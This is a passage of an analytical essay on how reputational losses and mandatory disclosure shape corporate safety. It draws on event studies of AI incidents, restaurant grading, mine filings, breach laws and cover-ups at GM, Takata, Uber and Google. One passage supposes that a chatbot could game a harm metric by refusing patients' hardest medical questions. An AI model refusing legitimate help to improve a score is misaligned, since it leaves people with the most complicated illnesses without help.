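Fraud hurts investors, and pollution mostly hurts neighbours who may never have bought anything from the firm. That could explain the contrast, but fraud and pollution differ in many other ways. A better test would compare the two kinds of victim within one industry under one regulator.

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, measured reputational losses for firms punished by British financial regulators. The British process suits an event study because regulators make a single public announcement that also states the full penalty. In the United States, news of a case tends to arrive in pieces, so researchers have to add up several price movements. They found reputational losses of nearly nine times the fine where the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, and none where it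 had harmed third parties. An earlier draft (2011) described the effect of fines for harming third parties on share prices as, if anything, weakly positive. Perhaps investors had feared worse, or were pleased to learn how profitable the misconduct had been.

This is probably because third parties have no business or investment to withdraw, and most customers and investors don't leave over harm to strangers. In a VoxEU article, Armour and his co-authors concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties for wrongs against third parties. They noted that regulators had since begun to do so by sanctioning banks for misconduct involving LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, and in foreign exchange markets. Those sanctions were far larger than the fines in the study's sample. The ratio of nine therefore calls for some caution, because nine times a small fine can still be a small sum.

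The evidence that harming customers is expensive is weaker than it first looks. Contaminated meat harms customers about as directly as anything can, but it cost only 1.15%, and the car recalls may have cost nothing measurable. The heavy losses came mostly where a firm had misled or mistreated the people it traded with, so much of the penalty may be for dishonesty rather than for the harm itself.

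If so, this matters for whether a company should announce a fault or fix it quietly, which depends on how the loss from announcing compares with the loss from exposure. If the loss from announcing is 1.15%, as for a dangerous meat recall, and the loss from exposure is 25 points, as for accounting fraud, the ratio is about one in twenty, compared with one in three in the earlier invented example. A company should then own up even if a quiet fix would come to light only 5% of the time.

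The one-in-twenty estimate is almost certainly too low. Investors rely on a firm's accounts to value it, so false accounts alarm them in a way that a hidden product fault may not. A proper estimate would compare faults that companies announced themselves with faults of the same kind that others exposed. The studies of recalls and fraud don't make that comparison.

### Share prices after AI incidents

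There is much less research on AI, and it is much more recent. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is an event study of 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. Share prices fell on average, and they fell more for small firms and in more recent years. The recent failures may have been worse, or investors may have become more attentive to them.

Song and his co-authors also ranked types of failure by their effect on firm value. Accuracy failures had the largest effect, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures. This ranking partly matches the contrast between customers and third parties. An inaccurate answer hurts the customer who relied on it, while unfair treatment often falls on job applicants or borrowers who never chose the system. Privacy fits less well, because leaked data often belong to customers, yet privacy failures ranked below safety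 failures.

Losses were much larger in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024), where five American banks and financial firms lost an average of 21.04% of their value shortly after AI incidents, while the rest of the industry lost 0.13% over three days. With only five firms, one collapse could produce that average. It would be about 21% if four firms lost 2% each and the fifth lost 97%. Firms with incidents also had weaker cash flows and a higher risk of bankruptcy, but this may be because troubled firms are more prone to incidents.

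The most relevant result for disclosure comes from Tianqi Jiang and three co-authors, who studied in 2026 how stock prices respond to AI incidents. As Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, summarise it, prices react less when the company had already disclosed the AI risk in question. At first sight, this means that openness pays. There are at least three explanations, though, and they have different implications for a company deciding what to publish:

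- **Investors had already marked the shares down.** The company then paid its penalty earlier, on the day of the warning or gradually afterwards, and saved little or nothing by being open.
- **Investors trust a company that warned them.** They read the incident as bad luck and not as something the managers had hidden. Openness would then earn a real reward.
- **Careful companies disclose more.** Their incidents may be milder or easier to repair, and the disclosure itself may do nothing.

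Checking how the price moved when the company published the warning could distinguish the first explanation from the second. Testing the third would require a rule that forces careless companies to disclose too. Whichever explanation is right, the finding concerns warnings about a type of risk, often a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. A company that writes "our systems may produce inaccurate output" in an annual filing hasn't admitted any particular failure, so the result doesn't show how investors would treat one that did.

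Some evidence suggests that investors mark down companies for AI risk before a failure occurs. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) sorted listed American companies by their existing ESG scores, which rate how firms manage environmental, social and governance risks. They excluded technology companies in order to study firms that use AI rather than build it. In the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, shares in the worst-rated fifth fell 2.9% relative to expectations, and those in the best-rated fifth rose about 1%.

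The effect was stronger among firms more exposed to AI, and came mainly from the social part of the score, especially the handling of private data. Analysts didn't change their profit forecasts, but options that pay out if a share price collapses became relatively more expensive for badly rated firms. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors had begun to worry about rare disasters. The difference between middling and excellent firms was small, so this kind of pressure mostly affects the worst-rated firms.

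It is less clear whether the penalty lasted. Among firms with high AI exposure, buying the badly rated shares and betting against the well-rated ones would have earned about 55% between January 2023 and December 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this as the reward for carrying a risk. It could equally mean that investors had overreacted and the badly rated firms later regained several times the value they had lost. In that case, their managers would have had little reason to become more careful.

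Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) points out that news about one AI company also moves the shares of others. This can distort the estimated loss, because the method subtracts the market's movement from the firm's. If an incident at one firm drags down the whole market by 1%, the formula leaves that 1% out of the firm's loss. Ceccarelli and Wang found an example of such a spillover. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, which the press at the time linked to disputes over safety, the shares of badly rated companies again did worse than those of well-rated ones, even though OpenAI had no listed shares and these companies merely used AI.

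### Developers without a share price

An event study needs a share price, and many of the companies that matter most here have not had one. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents recorded up to early September 2026, and 6,771 of them involved no company registered with the American securities regulator. Some of these will involve public bodies or foreign companies. But OpenAI, which was privately held, was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, and Anthropic was also high on the list. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, partly blame a 2012 change in the law that lets large private firms avoid public reporting, and want it reversed.

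Investors value a private company when they put in new money. These valuations come months apart, and a developer may release several models and suffer several incidents in between, so nobody can tell how much any one incident cost. If the company later listed on the stock market, its share price would help measure only the incidents after the listing.

Losses at the largest companies are hard to detect even when their shares are publicly traded. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to company filings. If a chatbot failure cost a $2 trillion company $2 billion, its shares would fall by 0.1%, far less than they move on an ordinary day. The absence of a visible fall is therefore weak evidence that a large company lost nothing. The difficulty of detecting these losses may also partly explain the finding that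 small firms lose more.

Usage data would be better evidence. The share-price studies measure what investors expect customers to do, so they cannot show whether people stopped using a product after the AI incidents of 2026. As in an event study, researchers could predict a chatbot's number of users from its earlier growth and its rivals' growth, then compare the prediction with the actual number after the incident.

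Comparing a chatbot's growth with a rival's can overstate the users lost after an incident, because some of them move to the rival. Suppose two chatbots each have 100 million users and normally gain 5 million a month. After an incident at the first, 2 million of its users move to the second. The first gains 3 million that month and the second gains 7 million, so the gap suggests a loss of 4 million users, twice the real figure. Predicting the first chatbot's growth from its own past avoids this error, but then a drop caused by a school holiday can look like an effect of the incident. Many people also use several chatbots and would shift some of their questions without closing an account, so hours of use would be more informative than the number of users.

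Business customers would react more slowly. A company that has built its customer service around one model can't replace it in a week, so the developer's loss may appear only when the contract comes up for renewal. The customer may also demand tougher terms, such as a lower price, a right to audit the model or a promise to pay for any damage. Karpoff and his co-authors count such changes in terms as part of lost reputation. A developer could keep every customer and still lose a lot of money, which a count of lost customers would miss.

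Regulators could collect direct costs too, as they already do for banks. In *AI and Operational Losses*, McLemore and Mihov (2025) used supervisory data on large American bank groups and found that those investing more in AI had higher operational losses per dollar of assets, mainly from outside fraud, problems with clients and system failures. Supervisors receive these figures whether or not the failure becomes public. The same data from AI developers would give economists the direct costs to subtract from a company's total loss when estimating the reputational penalty, but wouldn't measure the penalty itself.

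Hiring may be the most sensitive of these measures, because employees learn of failures before outsiders do. A developer that loses its reputation among researchers would have to pay more to recruit them or have more offers turned down. Resignations from a safety team could rise before the public knows of any fault. But rivals also recruit researchers with very high pay, and resignation figures don't separate people who leave for that reason from those who leave in protest.

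## Where has publicity made products safer?

Share prices indicate what a failure costs a company, but not whether the company becomes more careful afterwards. The best evidence on that comes from laws that made firms publish their safety records, because researchers can compare those firms with others the law did not cover or had not yet covered. Since publication was mandatory, these cases are weak evidence about whether companies disclose their safety records voluntarily. The safety gains are usually modest, and in the most famous case they are probably smaller than people long believed.

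### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. From January 1998, inspectors gave an A for a score of 90 to 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Restaurants that scored lower got a card showing only the number. The county had inspected kitchens for years, so the main change was that diners could see the results.

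Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed more than 13,000 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. The average score rose from about 75 to about 90, but much of that rise came from changes in how inspectors awarded points. After adjusting for those changes, Jin and Leslie attributed a gain of 4.4 points, or 5.3%, to compulsory cards. Every restaurant inspected after January 1998 received a card, so this estimate relies mainly on comparing scores before and after the cards became compulsory.

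The evidence on revenue has a better comparison group. Inspectors visited at random times, so restaurants still waiting for their first card could show what would have happened without one. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Where display was compulsory, customers responded to the grades. Revenue rose 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell 1% at those with a C. For an average restaurant, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year.

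Some cities in the county were slow to adopt the rule, and restaurants there could choose whether to post their card. Their scores rose by 3.9%, almost as much as where posting was mandatory. The unravelling argument predicts roughly this, since clean restaurants gain by posting and diners become suspicious of those that don't. But owners may also have been preparing for a rule they expected soon, and Jin and Leslie warn against reading much into the similarity.

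Jin and Leslie checked hospital records because higher scores could also have come from more lenient inspectors. In 1998, admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences because they subtract the change in a place without the new policy from the change in a place with it. With their full model, Jin and Leslie estimated a reduction of about 20%.

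*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grading. Officials or commentators cited the hospital finding in 61% of the adoption debates the researchers identified.

Ho and his co-authors then showed that the finding does not hold up. The comparison is valid only if Los Angeles and the rest of California would have followed the same path without the cards, and they would not have. A few years earlier, Southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, which investigators traced mainly to eggs from one large ranch. Cases there peaked around 1994 and were already falling when the cards arrived, while Northern California had no such outbreak to recover from.

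Ho and colleagues ran Jin and Leslie's model on the other counties of Southern California, as if they had introduced restaurant grade cards in 1998. The model produced a drop in illness as large as the one in Los Angeles, although none of these counties had changed its grading. In Orange County, reported salmonella cases fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues used the southern counties as the comparison group, the effect of the cards disappeared.

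In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) accepted that the decline was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, but maintained that it was pronounced compared with central and northern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible. San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford is from New York, and inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants. Benefits spreading from the cards should have appeared in Los Angeles first and elsewhere later, but the model shows the same drop everywhere in the first quarter of 1998.

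Ho and his co-authors have the stronger argument. They did not re-examine the scores or the revenue, so it still looks as if the cards changed where people ate and gave restaurants a reason to score well. But the hospital records were also the main evidence that lenient grading didn't explain the higher scores, and without them we can't be sure how much cleaner the kitchens became. The Transparency Policy Project reports that the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003, which could reflect cleaner kitchens, more lenient inspectors or both. Ho's earlier work on New York's grades found that inspectors differed so much that the grades were unreliable.

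In *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, Jin and Leslie (2009) found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to stay clean, because a dirty branch damages the name that all the branches share. Franchisees, who run a branch as their own business, tended to free-ride on that name. Posting hygiene grades brought a significant improvement beyond what reputation had achieved, and Jin and Leslie concluded that reputation may be a poor substitute for full information.

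Where information appears also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study done with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, examined what happened when Yelp showed the city's hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Intentions to buy fell by 12% at restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher scores. A warning message on the worst offenders' pages cut intentions to buy by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second warning.

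### Mine-safety records in financial filings

American mining offers a cleaner test of whether prominence matters, because a law put already public information where more people would read it. Twenty-nine miners died in April 2010 when West Virginia's Upper Big Branch coal mine exploded. Inspectors had issued the mine more than 600 citations for safety violations in the previous 18 months, according to State of the Planet, a Columbia University news site. The federal mine-safety agency publishes such records on its website, but few investors looked there.

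Congress responded with a provision in the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) put it into effect with *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011), a rule that requires mine owners that file with the SEC to list safety violations, citations and deaths in their regular reports. They must also file a special notice when they receive certain serious orders, such as one for imminent danger.

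Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines whose owners file with the SEC against mines whose owners do not. Citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% at the mines covered by the Dodd-Frank disclosure rule, relative to the others, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* Productivity, measured in tonnes dug per hour, fell by 0.9%. Slower and more careful work would explain both the safety improvement and the drop in productivity.

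Mine operators report their own injuries, and an owner worried about investors might report fewer of them. But federal inspectors issue the citations, which fell by a similar proportion, so under-reporting probably does not explain the whole effect. A bigger worry is that the explosion may have drawn the attention of inspectors and the public mainly to large listed mining companies, which might then have improved without any new filings.

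Christensen and his co-authors think the filings worked by making investors more aware of safety. When a company filed a notice of an imminent danger order, mutual funds reduced their holdings by more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the agency's website. Funds that market themselves as socially responsible reacted most. The median share-price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse when a citation appeared both in a filing and on the website.

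*Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures*, however, found that the share prices of coal-mining firms did not react to the safety incidents in their regular reports. Both results can be right, since a quarterly list may not be news to investors in the way a special notice is. But if investors ignore the lists, the filings may have made mines safer partly by getting managers to pay attention. A chief executive has to certify the company's quarterly and annual reports, and so has a reason to ask about injuries that head office might once have left to the mine's manager.

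This case also conflicts with the finding that British investors ignored harm to third parties. Miners are neither customers nor investors, yet their injuries fell when investors could see the figures. The difference may be that some funds had promised their clients that they would consider such harm, and could withdraw money because of it.

### Letters about stolen data

Between 2003 and 2018 every American state passed a law requiring organisations to tell people when a breach had exposed their personal data. Legislators hoped that people who received a letter could freeze their credit or close an account before a thief used it, and that firms would improve their security to avoid the expense and embarrassment of sending letters.

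A count of breaches is a poor way to test this, for the same reason that a count of AI incidents is hard to read. Firms that once kept quiet start to report, so the count goes up even if security improves. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, looked instead at complaints of identity theft that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. States adopted their laws at different times, so those without a law served as the comparison group. In simplified form, the model is

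complaints = usual level in the state + national level in that period + β × law in force + other influences

The other influences include income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud, and β is the effect of the law. Romanosky and his co-authors found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. This estimate would be misleading if states had passed the laws because identity theft was becoming a serious problem, so in an earlier draft they checked whether states with more identity theft had adopted the laws sooner, and found that those states had not.

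The data are still rough because many victims never complain, and in one survey 56% did not know how the thief got their details. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found that the laws did not reduce the number or size of breaches, or the misuse of stolen data in the longer term. The reporting problem affects their breach counts, but the result on misuse is harder to dismiss. They suggest that inconsistent standards and poor public access to breach information may explain the lack of effect.

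*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2023) offers a way to reconcile the findings by comparing laws with different requirements. It compares each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states, chosen so that the mix had tracked the state's complaints before the change. The basic duty to write to customers reduced reports of identity theft by 3–5%, while laws that also made firms notify state regulators reduced them by about 10%. Reports rose by about 5% where states made firms send letters even about low-risk breaches.

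Kesari concludes that provisions meant to punish firms through their reputation might be counterproductive. The 5% rise is weak support for such a strong claim, because a flood of letters may lead more people to check their accounts and complain. But other evidence suggests that reputational pressure is weak. An event study that Romanosky and colleagues cite found that share prices fell by 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, and that the loss did not last. Any good these laws do probably comes mostly from regulators and from people protecting themselves, which people could not do if companies fixed breaches without telling them.

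### Surgeons and the sickest patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations. They adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, using facts such as age and medical history. But a surgeon examining a patient can see signs of danger that such formulas omit.

Suppose the formula gives each of a surgeon's 100 patients a 3% risk of dying. The surgeon can tell that 90 of them really face a 2% risk and the other ten a 12% risk. Operating on everyone leads to three deaths on average, as the formula predicts. If the surgeon turns away the ten, the expected death rate falls to 2%, and the surgeon appears a third better than predicted without being any more skilful.

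*Is More Information Better?*, a 2003 paper by David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite, compared elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere, before and after publication. It found that doctors and hospitals did select their patients in this way. The cards also helped match patients to suitable hospitals, but on balance spending rose and health worsened, especially for the sickest. Ho and colleagues cite the paper's conclusion that the cards made society worse off, but the paper limited this to the short run. Hospitals may have learned to use the figures better later.

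As in Los Angeles, the pressure worked through customers. Surgeons risked losing patients and referrals, so they responded to the published number. But surgeons can also improve their numbers by choosing healthier patients, an option restaurants largely lack.

### What the successes have in common

The rules with the clearest results gave the public a simple, independently checked measure for comparing firms on a harm that someone with influence cared about.

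| Case | Simple measure | Outside inspector | Comparison between firms | Who cared about the harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | A letter | The county | Easy | Diners, for themselves | Higher scores; effect on illness unproven |
| Mine filings | Citations, injuries | Federal inspectors, for citations | Possible | Some investors | 13% fewer injuries |
| Breach letters | None | None | Hard | People whose data thieves took | From no effect to 10% fewer reports of identity theft |
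| Surgeons' cards | Death rate | The states | Easy | Patients | Worse health for the sickest |

Four cases are too few to prove that these conditions matter, and the surgeons' report cards met all of them and still did harm. Those being measured must also be unable to improve their scores by changing whom they serve.

Nearly all of this is harder with AI systems. A Los Angeles inspector took off five points for food at the wrong temperature and three for evidence of cockroaches. A general-purpose chatbot gives medical advice, writes software and keeps lonely people company, and a single grade could hide a serious weakness in any one of these. The developer may also replace the model a few weeks after the test. A company judged publicly by its share of harmful medical answers could do what the surgeons did and have its chatbot refuse the hardest questions. Its score would improve, but people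 with the most complicated illnesses would get no help.

Outside inspection is easiest for faults that appear often. Providers of face-analysis systems narrowed the gaps in their error rates after an independent audit published them, and the auditors could find those gaps by testing the systems themselves. Rare faults are harder to inspect from outside because the records that would reveal them belong to the company. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of the AI incidents in the study. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Restaurant inspection also took a lot of staff time, with Los Angeles County carrying out about 75,000 inspections in 2003.

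Public scorecards can rank AI developers on policies and test results, but not on how often a general-purpose chatbot harms someone. That comparison would require a common definition of an incident, which the public databases lack, and figures for how much people use each product, which companies seldom publish in full. Blame is also hard to assign when a bank builds its customer-service chatbot on another company's model, because the bank, much like a franchise holder, is protected by the other company's well-known name.

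Of the conditions for publicity to work, the audience's concern varies the most. Users care about wrong answers because they suffer from them. Allmendinger and colleagues found that American financial filings had covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which an AI system failed or came under attack, but for only 2% of incidents that damaged public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. A filing rule like the one for mines might reach some of those harms if investors took an interest. Evidence from pollution is somewhat encouraging. A 1997 study by Konar and Cohen found that after American factories had to publish their toxic emissions, the firms whose shares fell most went on to cut emissions the most, although the heaviest polluters may also have had the easiest cuts to make.

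Such a rule would have to require companies to report counts of actual events. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to warn of cyberattacks whether or not they were especially exposed, and their warnings became less useful for predicting which companies would suffer a breach.

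## When have companies hidden faults they knew about?

The laws in those studies left firms little choice about publishing. Companies that do have a choice sometimes keep quiet, and the best evidence of why comes from courts and official inquiries, which can obtain internal emails and question staff under oath. Such records exist for General Motors' ignition switch, Takata's airbags, Uber's 2016 data breach and a flaw Google found in its social network Google+ in 2018. Fear of reputational damage is the main recorded reason only in Google's case. It probably also contributed at Uber and during the last 20 months of GM's delay. GM's earlier failures owed more to cost and disorganization, and Takata lied to win orders.

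### General Motors' ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small GM cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a driver's knee could knock the key out of the "run" position, which shut off the engine, the power steering and the module that fires the airbags. GM admitted most of the facts of the case in 2015 in return for a suspension of criminal charges, and prosecutors attached its admissions to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015).

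GM had specified that turning the ignition key should take a torque of at least 15 newton-centimetres. In the supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002, the switches fell short of that. The engineer in charge wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and approved it anyway, because fixing it risked delay and other electrical problems.

By 2004 GM staff, customers and journalists were reporting stalls. GM opened the first of six engineering inquiries that November and closed it in March 2005, having decided that no fix was "an acceptable business case". One rejected fix, a change to the key, would have cost less than a dollar a car. Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, describes a notice that GM sent to dealers, but not consumers, in February 2005, warning that the car could stall. Later that year GM replaced the notice with a bulletin that left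 out the word "stall". A manager ordered the omission to avoid attracting the attention of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car safety regulator. The bulletin offered complaining customers a small plastic insert for the key, but only about 430 of them got one.

In April 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger one for new cars and, against GM's normal practice, kept the same part number. This quiet fix protected later buyers but not people who already owned the cars. The unchanged part number also misled GM. Investigators noticed in 2012 that cars built after 2006 performed better, but they could not see that the part had changed, and the engineer denied making any relevant change.

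Outsiders connected the ignition switch to the airbags long before GM did. After two teenagers died in a Wisconsin crash in 2006, a police officer and a team at Indiana University each concluded that the key had slipped and disabled the airbags. GM's engineers made the connection in early 2012, when a group at a salvage yard noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned and measured the force with a fishing scale. Tests with better instruments confirmed the result that May. The law required GM to report a safety defect within five working days, but GM took about 20 months. During that time, its dealers sold used cars with a certificate that the ignition met safety standards, and another person died.

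Lawsuits eventually exposed the fault. Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* reports that a plaintiff's expert compared old and new switches and found the difference. GM began its recall in February 2014 and later extended it to about 2.6 million cars. International Business Times reported that the recall cost about $1.7 billion. GM also forfeited $900 million to the government, compensated victims and dismissed 15 employees. It acknowledged 15 deaths in its 2015 agreement, but IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) reported 124 confirmed deaths and 275 confirmed serious injuries.

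### Takata's airbags

Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators that could burst and spray metal fragments at drivers and passengers. It admitted giving carmakers false test data from 2000 to 2015, and its executives kept the truth from the carmakers even after inflators began rupturing and injuring people, according to JURIST's *Takata company pleads guilty to air bag fraud* (2017).

According to prosecutors, Takata sent the false reports to persuade carmakers to buy the inflators (Fortune, 2017). A Justice Department official accused the company of "putting profits and production schedules ahead of safety". This is the kind of cheating that Klein and Leffler described, where a seller charges for good quality and delivers something worse. Takata's reputation for these inflators had been built on false data from the start, so it had no honest reputation to protect.

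Ruptured airbag inflators exposed Takata's cover-up. By early 2017, ten carmakers had recalled more than 31 million cars, and Fortune linked at least 16 deaths to the inflators. Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud and agreed to pay $1 billion. According to Gardner Web's *Takata Pleads Guilty to Wire Fraud in Airbag Inflator Cover-Up*, this included a $25 million fine and $125 million for a victims' fund. The remaining $850 million was to compensate the carmakers. Takata filed for bankruptcy a few months later.

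### Uber's breach and Google's flaw

On 4 November 2016 Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, testified to the Federal Trade Commission about a data breach two years earlier. Ten days later, hackers emailed him saying they had stolen more of Uber's data, which turned out to cover about 57 million passengers and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through a programme that normally rewards researchers for reporting flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, also knew about the breach. Sullivan told staff to keep it within the security team. Uber did not tell the commission or the drivers whose licence numbers the hackers had taken, although state laws required it to notify the drivers.

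Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive in 2017, ordered an investigation and announced the breach that November. Uber paid $148 million to settle with the American states. In 2022 a federal jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and concealing a crime, and a judge later sentenced him to three years' probation.

In March 2018, Google engineers discovered that since 2015 outside apps had been able to read details that Google+ users had shared only with friends. They fixed the flaw immediately. Google kept the relevant logs for only two weeks, so it could not identify everyone affected, but it estimated from those logs that the flaw had exposed up to 500,000 accounts. It found no sign that any app developer had misused the data.

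Google discovered a flaw in its social network, Google+, in the same month as the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Google's legal and policy staff warned in a memo that disclosure would probably lead to Google "coming into the spotlight alongside or even instead of Facebook", and that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would almost certainly have to testify to Congress. An internal committee decided against telling users, and Pichai learned of the plan. *The Wall Street Journal* exposed the flaw on 8 October 2018. Google announced it the same day and said it would close the consumer version of Google+. Shares in Alphabet, its parent company, fell about 1% that day. In 2024 Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit over the concealment.

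### Was it fear for reputation?

A company can also keep quiet because it fears court-ordered damages. In some organisations, nobody with the power to act has all the facts, so nobody decides to hide anything.

Google's memo is the best evidence that companies hide faults to protect their reputations, because staff wrote in it that they feared a political and public reaction. Fear of liability explains less, since Google knew of no victims to compensate and its privacy office had concluded that the flaw didn't meet the company's thresholds for telling users. Internal confusion doesn't explain the decision, because it went up to the chief executive.

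The motives at Uber are harder to separate. Disclosing the breach would have embarrassed the company, but it would also have risked penalties during a federal investigation and exposed Sullivan, who had just testified about how well Uber protected its data. Breaking the notification laws increased what Uber would owe if anyone found out, so staying silent made sense only if the people who knew expected the breach to remain secret.

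Confusion explains much of how GM handled its ignition-switch fault up to 2011. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes the finding of Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate, that the fault had passed through "an astonishing number of committees" without any identifiable decision-maker. Staff had classed the resulting stalls as a customer-satisfaction problem, so they weighed repairs against cost and never asked whether the cars were safe to drive. The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* summarised the finding as engineering ignorance and dithering, not a deliberate cover-up.

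The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, called Valukas's report in effect a corporate defence against criminal charges. Valukas chaired a law firm that already worked for GM, and the Justice Department addressed its 2015 agreement with GM to him as one of the company's lawyers. The group also objected that he had ignored 2,004 death and injury claims that GM had reported to the regulator for the recalled models. Those claims show that GM had plenty of warning signs, but not that anyone had traced them to the switch. Official accounts are often partly negotiated. In the Takata case, a lawyer for some victims complained that the plea agreement contained misleading statements that could help carmakers avoid paying.

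In May 2012, a GM engineer presented the cause at a meeting chaired by a vice president. Staff then kept the investigation "offline", outside the normal recall process, so confusion cannot explain the company's last 20 months of delay.

GM staff delayed the recall until the company could present, explain and handle the problem all at once, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*. During the delay, they twice assured NHTSA that GM dealt promptly with safety defects. The most natural reading is that they wanted to control how the news looked, although prosecutors did not identify whose reaction worried them. The penalty for delay was also weak, since Congress had attached no criminal penalty to missing the five-day deadline for reporting a defect.

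Liability pushed GM both to hide the fault and to investigate it. In early 2011 an engineer told GM's lawyers that the switch position had disabled the airbags in a fatal Tennessee crash. That raised the prospect of punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish a defendant, and GM settled the case three months later, before a jury could hear the evidence. But the lawyers handling these claims also called an unusual meeting that July to get the safety investigators to act. Without the lawsuits, GM might have taken even longer to investigate. The lawyers did not insist on a recall, though. When a newly hired lawyer asked in July 2012 why there hadn't been one, colleagues replied that the engineers were still working on a solution.

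### Cyberattacks that companies kept quiet

Case histories can't show how common this behaviour is. In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) studied 276 attacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. They counted an attack as withheld if an outsider revealed it after the company had known about it for at least two days without announcing it, and as disclosed if the company announced it before or at the same time as outsiders. Companies either described the remaining 86 attacks as immaterial after outsiders found them or never commented on them.

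| | Disclosed by the company | Withheld, then revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 143 | 47 |
| Fall in share price around the news | 0.33% | 1.47% |
| Fall over the following month | 0.72% | 3.56% |
| Company's own estimate of damage, as a share of its market value | 0.62% (19 attacks) | 1.81% (13 attacks) |
| Average number of financial analysts following the company | 14.1 | 9.9 |

To estimate how readily companies hide attacks, Amir and his co-authors used Dye's model, in which investors mark down a silent company's shares a little. The markdown is the probability that it is hiding an attack, multiplied by the average loss from hidden attacks. A manager announces an attack if the announcement would cost less than this markdown and hides it otherwise. At the point where the manager is indifferent,

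loss from announcing = probability of hiding × average loss from hidden attacks

The estimate uses 3.56% as the average loss from hidden attacks. It also requires the largest loss that companies would still announce, but the data give only the average announced loss, 0.72%. If announced losses are spread evenly between zero and the largest, the largest is twice the average, or 1.44%, so companies would announce an attack that caused a 1% loss but hide one that caused a 3% loss. Dividing 1.44 by 3.56 gives about 0.40, which means companies announce an attack only when investors already think there is a 40% chance that they are hiding one.

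The 40% is how suspicious investors must be before a company discloses an attack, not the share of attacks that companies hide. It is also imprecise, because the fall after a voluntary announcement was too small to distinguish statistically from zero. The fall after exposure may include punishment for the concealment, which would make the true figure higher than 40%. The calculation also assumes that the hidden attacks that were exposed resemble those that never were.

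These data allow a comparison that was not possible in the recall and fraud studies, between faults that companies announced and similar faults that others exposed. Announcing cost 0.72% and exposure cost 3.56%. If announcing the withheld attacks would also have cost 0.72%, it would pay whenever the chance of exposure was above 20%. But by the companies' own estimates, the withheld attacks did about three times as much damage. If the loss from announcing grew in proportion, it would have been about 2.1%, and announcing would pay only when the chance of exposure was above about 59%. The damage figures cover just 32 attacks, so the real threshold could lie anywhere between the two. Amir and his co-authors think that outsiders discover very few attacks, in which case silence would usually pay at either threshold.

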